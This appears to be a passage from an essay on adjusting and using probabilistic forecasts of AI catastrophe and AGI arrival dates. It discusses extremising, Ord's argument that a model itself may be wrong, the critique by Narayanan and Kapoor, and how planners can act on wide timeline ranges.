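With s at 0.75, the middle 80% of the curve runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%, and the average is 1.3%. Doubling s to 1.5 widens this range to between 0.15% and 6.8% and raises the average to about 3%. The median stays the same, but the average rises because a probability of 1% can rise by many percentage points but fall by only one. For the same reason, widening the curve around a probability of 99% lowers the average.

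It therefore matters whether the published 1% was a median or an average. An average already includes the forecaster's doubts, so raising it to 3% would count them twice. A forecaster who becomes more uncertain but keeps the average at 1% must lower the median, in this case from about 0.75% to 0.32%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of a wide belief, when the median may be closer to what we would call their true belief. They regard this as one of several reasons why published risks may be inflated. But for a single decision the average is the right number to use, provided that the upper part of the distribution has some support. If the forecaster widened the distribution only to seem humble, the higher average has no support.

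Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a more specific reason to raise a tiny estimate. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

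Ord and his co-authors applied the idea to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10^−40. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the reasoning behind this figure was flawed, and one chance in a million of disaster if it was. The chance of disaster from flawed reasoning alone would then be one in a billion, which is 10^31 times the original estimate. Even if each assumed number were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the 10^−40 would make no meaningful difference to the total.

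The same calculation applies to AI, where the arguments are much less secure than in particle physics. Suppose someone's reasoning implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, fifty times as high. The same method can lower a large estimate. If an argument implies a 90% risk, but there is a 30% chance that it is flawed and the risk is really 5%, the overall risk is about 65%. As with dates, this is a mixture with a catch-all, and it still needs an anchor, which here is the risk if the argument fails. The advantage over halving the log-odds is that the forecaster has to state the anchor and can give reasons for it.

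Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong, so anyone who follows this advice has to guess. That is true, but leaving out the second term means guessing that it is zero, and for a stated risk of 10^−40, almost any other guess would be better.

### When probabilities should move away from 50%

Pooled forecasts often need to be moved further from 50%. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, who doubted Gelman's rule for stretching ranges, and several colleagues argued in 2014 that averages of many people's probabilities are too close to 50%. Han and Budescu summarise the two reasons. First, people judging an almost certain event have far more room to err downwards than upwards, which pulls the average down. Second, people who know they lack some information shade their answers towards 50%, even though others in the group may have that information.

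Suppose three people start at 50%, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who saw all three pieces would cube the odds of 7 to 3 and arrive at 93%. Moving the average away from 50% in this way is called extremising, and here the right γ is 3. If all three had seen the same evidence, the right γ would be 1, which leaves the average at 70%.

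Also in 2014, Mellers and colleagues tested the idea on more than 2,000 people who forecast geopolitical events in a tournament. The best γ for pooled forecasts was generally above 1, but sometimes below. Baron and colleagues found that experts' forecasts needed less extremising than other people's, and that medians needed less than averages. Both results fit the explanation, since experts are missing less information and a median is less sensitive to errors that all go in one direction.

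Softening suits a forecaster whose record shows overconfidence, such as one whose 90% forecasts have come true only 75% of the time, while extremising suits the average forecast of many people who each know something different. Human overconfidence alone doesn't determine which correction to use. Han and Budescu cite findings that most single probabilities are overconfident, but also that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. Softening a 1% forecast towards 50% would make that overestimation worse.

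Forecasts of an AI catastrophe probably need little extremising, because extremising is meant to combine private information and most forecasters have read the same public arguments. They differ mainly in how much weight they give those arguments. Few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, even though it offered money for persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

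The anchor matters here too. If three people start from a 5% risk and each has independent evidence that raises it to 10%, combining the evidence gives 33%. But the standard formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, so with a γ of 3 it would turn their average of 10% into 0.14%. The geopolitical tournament doesn't show which anchor to use for a risk that nearly everyone in a group puts below 50%.

The choice of averaging method can change the combined estimate more than the correction does. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile of AI experts' estimates was 12%, which Narayanan and Kapoor note was at least a hundred times the 25th percentile among superforecasters. The ordinary average of 12% and 0.12% is about 6%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.3%. Turner and colleagues, who also studied the geopolitical forecasts, got the best results by recalibrating individual probabilities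 and then averaging the log-odds. Nobody can check whether this would also work best for forecasts of extinction.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to correct?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities, however they are adjusted. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch is not a justification. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroid impacts should happen by counting small ones and applying physics, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a theory to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts made as an academic exercise or to help companies, or in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

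They think a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it is such weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, we would need something like a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

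These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under the log score. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough, because the cautious forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen and only about five would. That is enough to detect people who exaggerate risks of around 1%. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, and distinguishing a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand would take far more.

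They also suspect that the published risks are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with a movement that worries about existential risk. In the formula, this would be an error in τ rather than γ. Correcting it would mean lowering every estimate, so moving small ones towards 50% would make the error worse. They treat possible underestimates as outside their scope, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions.

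One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. They also want policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the danger is large. The reply seems right, because doubts about the numbers weaken an argument against restrictions that depends on a risk near zero as much as an argument for them that depends on a 10% risk.

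Another defence of these forecasts is that changes in them may be useful even if their level isn't. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Repeated surveys could show how beliefs about the risks are changing and what people expect different policies to achieve. The comparison is limited because economists eventually find out what inflation was.

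Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued more about AI itself than about the probabilities. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published that September, explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the scenario *AI 2027*. That is also a reason to be careful with averages, because a probability halfway between two worldviews may not describe a future that either side expects. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through control alone, without giving it the right goals. Evidence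 on either point would change a sensible estimate more than any general correction for overconfidence.

Some forecasters are trying to build a track record on smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of forecasting skill, in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. We may be able to check the forecasts of smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

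Extrapolating from these harms to extinction would be like doing the asteroid calculation without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal warns that the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but that this trend would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people worry about. A long record of smaller harms could show whether forecasters exaggerate them, and so could be used to estimate γ and τ for those harms. Using the same values for extinction would mean assuming that forecasters make the same errors about an event unlike any in the record.

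## Can a wide forecast still guide decisions?

A wide forecast can still guide decisions, because most decisions depend on the chance that AGI arrives before a particular date, not on the whole range. Stretching a forecast changes that chance a lot for some dates and not at all for others. This is true even in the running example, where stretching by 1.9 turns a range of 2 to 12.5 years into one of 0.9 to 28.5 years, which critics say is too wide for anyone to act on.

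### Three choices

Suppose a company is considering a precaution that helps only if AGI arrives within 2 years, a researcher is considering a 5-year project, and a government is considering a 12.5-year project. The two projects help only if they finish before AGI arrives. The table shows the chance that each effort helps. Its last column uses the catch-all mixture, which gives 20% weight to a broad distribution with a median of 25 years.

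| Choice | Running example | Stretched by 1.9 | Catch-all mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution for arrival within 2 years | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Project that needs 5 years | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Project that needs 12.5 years | 10% | 25% | 22% |

If the precaution costs $15 million and would save $100 million, the company should reject it under the original forecast, because the expected saving is $10 million. Under the stretched forecast the expected saving is $25 million, so the company should go ahead. If it can't tell which forecast is right, it should go ahead if the stretched one has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

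Stretching also reduces how much the slow project has to be worth to be the better choice, from five times as much as the 5-year project to twice as much.

Stretching therefore changes decisions that depend on the tails but not those that depend on the median. The method of widening also matters, because the mixture strengthens the case for the slow project almost as much as stretching does but slightly weakens the case for the precaution.

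Widening the forecast matters much less for projects that produce benefits gradually. If the 12.5-year project produced its benefits evenly over time, it would on average deliver 47% of them before AGI under the original forecast and 50% under the stretched one.

The critics are right that extreme widening would make a forecast useless for choosing between projects. Under the original forecast, a 2-year project has a 90% chance of finishing before AGI and a 12.5-year project has a 10% chance. One stretch changes these to 75% and 25%, and three stretches change them to 57% and 43%. If the stretching continued forever, every project would have a 50% chance, however long it took.

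### Ord's advice to planners

Ord's essay for Forethought argues that nearly everyone should have a broad forecast, but most of it is about what to do with one. He points out that Kokotajlo's distribution gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

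He recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may hedge too much, to the point of betting on early arrival.

Ord also advises including slow projects in the overall portfolio, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students. By 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, different governments and a much stronger Chinese chip industry. He therefore suggests being less attached to plans that depend on today's circumstances, and less willing to compromise one's values to please whoever is in power now.

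His main example is a book, which takes about five years to go from plan to real impact. He sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

The 80% comes from Ord's late median, not the width of his forecast. A forecast with the same 12-year median but the narrower width of the running example would give an 11% chance of arrival within five years, so the book would keep 89% of its value. In the running example, the book keeps only 50%, whether or not the forecast is stretched.

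### Do early dates deserve most of the effort?

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but commented that most people should still focus on early AGI, because work on it has more leverage. He thinks early AGI is more dangerous and also easier to plan for, since the world will have changed less by then. He also expects work aimed at early AGI to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, more so than work aimed at late AGI would be if it comes early. Another commenter doubted that preparing for early AGI does little harm if AGI comes late, since AI companies have used the prospect of early AGI to justify pushing ahead.

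Much of this disagreement comes down to dates. On Ord's forecast, work that matters only if transformative AI arrives within five years must achieve four times as much in that case as other work would achieve in the later cases. Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within five years, so for him any advantage in leverage is enough. (His milestone may come earlier than Ord's, which would explain part of the gap.)

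Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), published two months before Ord's essay, argues that leverage depends on the problem and on what a person has to offer. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more the better the future that follows, and the note estimates that this future would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because early arrival makes it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

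Researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage that. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work on improving the future in other ways probably has the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away. Forethought calls these conclusions rough, and they depend on contestable judgements, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it. But they suggest that a wide forecast can be used to have different people prepare for different dates, instead of everyone hedging.

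### Uncertainty as an excuse

Scott Alexander's 2023 blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a common misuse of uncertainty, which is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, that extinction from AI was one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI.

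Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but it would be strange to conclude that we were safe. He then considers two arguments Cowen might be making. The first is that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so the base rate is low. Alexander answers that, by his count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which would make the base rate close to 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. But that assumes the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by listing more of them.

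He also says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% chance, but that figure, like the 1%, depends on how we divide up the possibilities. He doesn't need it to answer Cowen, because he only has to show that ignorance isn't evidence of safety.

If AI experts' date ranges for AGI are too narrow, widening them raises the chance of AGI within two years. A minister who hears that the experts are overconfident would therefore be wrong to conclude that there is no hurry. That conclusion would need other support, such as evidence that the forecasts are too early.

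Another misuse is to pick whichever date in the range is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because experts also find it credible that it won't. Elsewhere he says a sensible mayor would prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and start building lava defences in case it doesn't.

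Waiting for better forecasts isn't a good alternative either. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

### Should plans depend on forecasts at all?

Some people think AI forecasts get too much attention, however wide they are. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that a plan is probably too fragile if every new forecast changes it. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, and she thinks a pause is a good idea on almost any timeline. She has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster but worse alternatives. In her view, they forget that a project can do good before it is finished and that AGI may well arrive after the median forecast date.

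Wide forecasts give her argument some support. If news moves the median of the running example from five years to six, the chance that a 5-year project finishes in time rises from 50% to 60%. If the forecast is stretched by a factor of 1.9, the same news raises that chance only to 55%. A forecaster with a wide range therefore has less reason to change plans when the median moves by a year, though strong evidence should move a wide forecast's median further than a narrow one's.

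Large differences in AGI timelines still matter for decisions. A commenter called tlevin listed decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, including whether to go to graduate school, how quickly philanthropists should spend their money, and which politicians to try to influence. Another commenter pointed out that even a campaign for a pause has to decide how fast to use up its people and funds.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and careers, agreed that nobody should change plans from month to month. But he thought forecasts had moved so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people ought to reconsider their plans. He also thought that spending years building up skills or an organisation could increase a person's impact about tenfold, which would easily outweigh the risk of being too late. In the running example, a 12.5-year project has a 10% chance of finishing in time, so a tenfold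 gain would only make it worth as much as work that has an immediate impact. After the forecast is stretched, the same project would be worth 2.5 times as much as the immediate work.

These replies seem right about choices that take years to reverse. Elmore's advice fits people who have already made such a choice and whose work would be much the same whether AGI came in five years or seven.

### How a range becomes a date

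Readers may mistake a wide forecast for a confident one. According to the AI Futures Project, *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* all implied that the group had been confident that a major AI milestone would arrive in 2027. That was only the single most likely year. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

When the group published a new model, several outlets compared its dates with the most likely year in the earlier forecast and reported a long delay. Some also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although those dates came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by less than three years, to December 2030.

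Stretching makes it easier to mistake the gap between a forecast's most likely date and its median for a delay. In the running example, the most likely date is about three years away and the median is five, so a reporter who compared the two would find a two-year delay even if nobody had changed their mind. After stretching by 1.9, the most likely date is less than ten months away, and the false delay would be more than four years.

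Organisations can also lose the uncertainty in their own forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by Greenblatt in late 2025, traces Anthropic's forecasts of what it calls powerful AI. Its chief executive had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. A later company post cited the same essay for the claim that "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt had to guess that this meant a probability of about 50%. His own figure at the time was about 6%, but without a figure from Anthropic he couldn't be sure whether they disagreed, or by how much.

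A very wide range has the opposite problem of seeming uninformative. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's forecast to a policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "4 years". In a discussion of the essay, he suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This gives listeners two dates and a rough probability for each, most of what they would need for the choices above.

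### How people judge wide and narrow ranges

Experiments suggest that people trust narrow ranges more until they learn the outcome. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 250 Americans about two geologists who had predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano. One predicted 25 to 35 km, and the other gave a much wider range that went up to 55 km. About 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and almost as many thought that geologist had more advanced models. But when the lava reached 45 or 55 km, they rated the wide forecast as much more correct.

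Stating a probability reversed the first judgement. In a second experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. This time, 87% of participants thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. The two forecasts were compatible, since both could come from the same distribution. But when the flood ended outside the narrow range and within the wide one, participants rated the wide forecast 6.1 out of 7 for correctness and the narrow one 3.2. They treated the miss as a mistake even though the geologist had said there was a 50% chance of one.

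*Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar preference for narrow ranges in five experiments with 923 people. Participants compared forecasts of temperature and sea level from two teams of scientists, and mostly said that the wider range conveyed more uncertainty. Even when asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wider one. In earlier studies the paper cites, people sometimes preferred a narrow range that missed the truth to a wide one that contained it, presumably because they were judging usefulness as well as accuracy.

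A forecaster who widens a range may therefore lose some credibility now and gain some later, though for AGI the gain could be decades away. Stating the probability along with the range should reduce the loss. But none of these experiments tested a range as wide as 0.9 to 28.5 years, and officials who work with forecasts may judge them differently from the students and paid online workers who took part.

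### Publishing the raw and adjusted forecasts together

Because the AI Futures Project publishes its model's output beside its members' final forecasts, someone who disagrees with an adjustment can undo it.

The drawback is that readers have more numbers to mix up. For each milestone, the group's table can include the most likely year, the median, and the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median of the simulated dates. After the mistaken news stories, the group changed its website to show the results from Kokotajlo's inputs first.

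The order of publication may also matter. *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, 2015) found that people had more trust in an expert who narrowed an earlier range than in one who widened it. A forecaster who releases a model's narrow range and widens it a month later may seem to have lost confidence, even if the correction was planned from the start. Releasing both ranges together, with the wider one as the headline, should make it clearer that the widening is part of the forecast.

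Forecasters also need to explain each adjustment they make to a model's output. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about 1.5 years earlier. These changes look inconsistent without his explanation that the model probably reaches the first milestone too early and then progresses too slowly.
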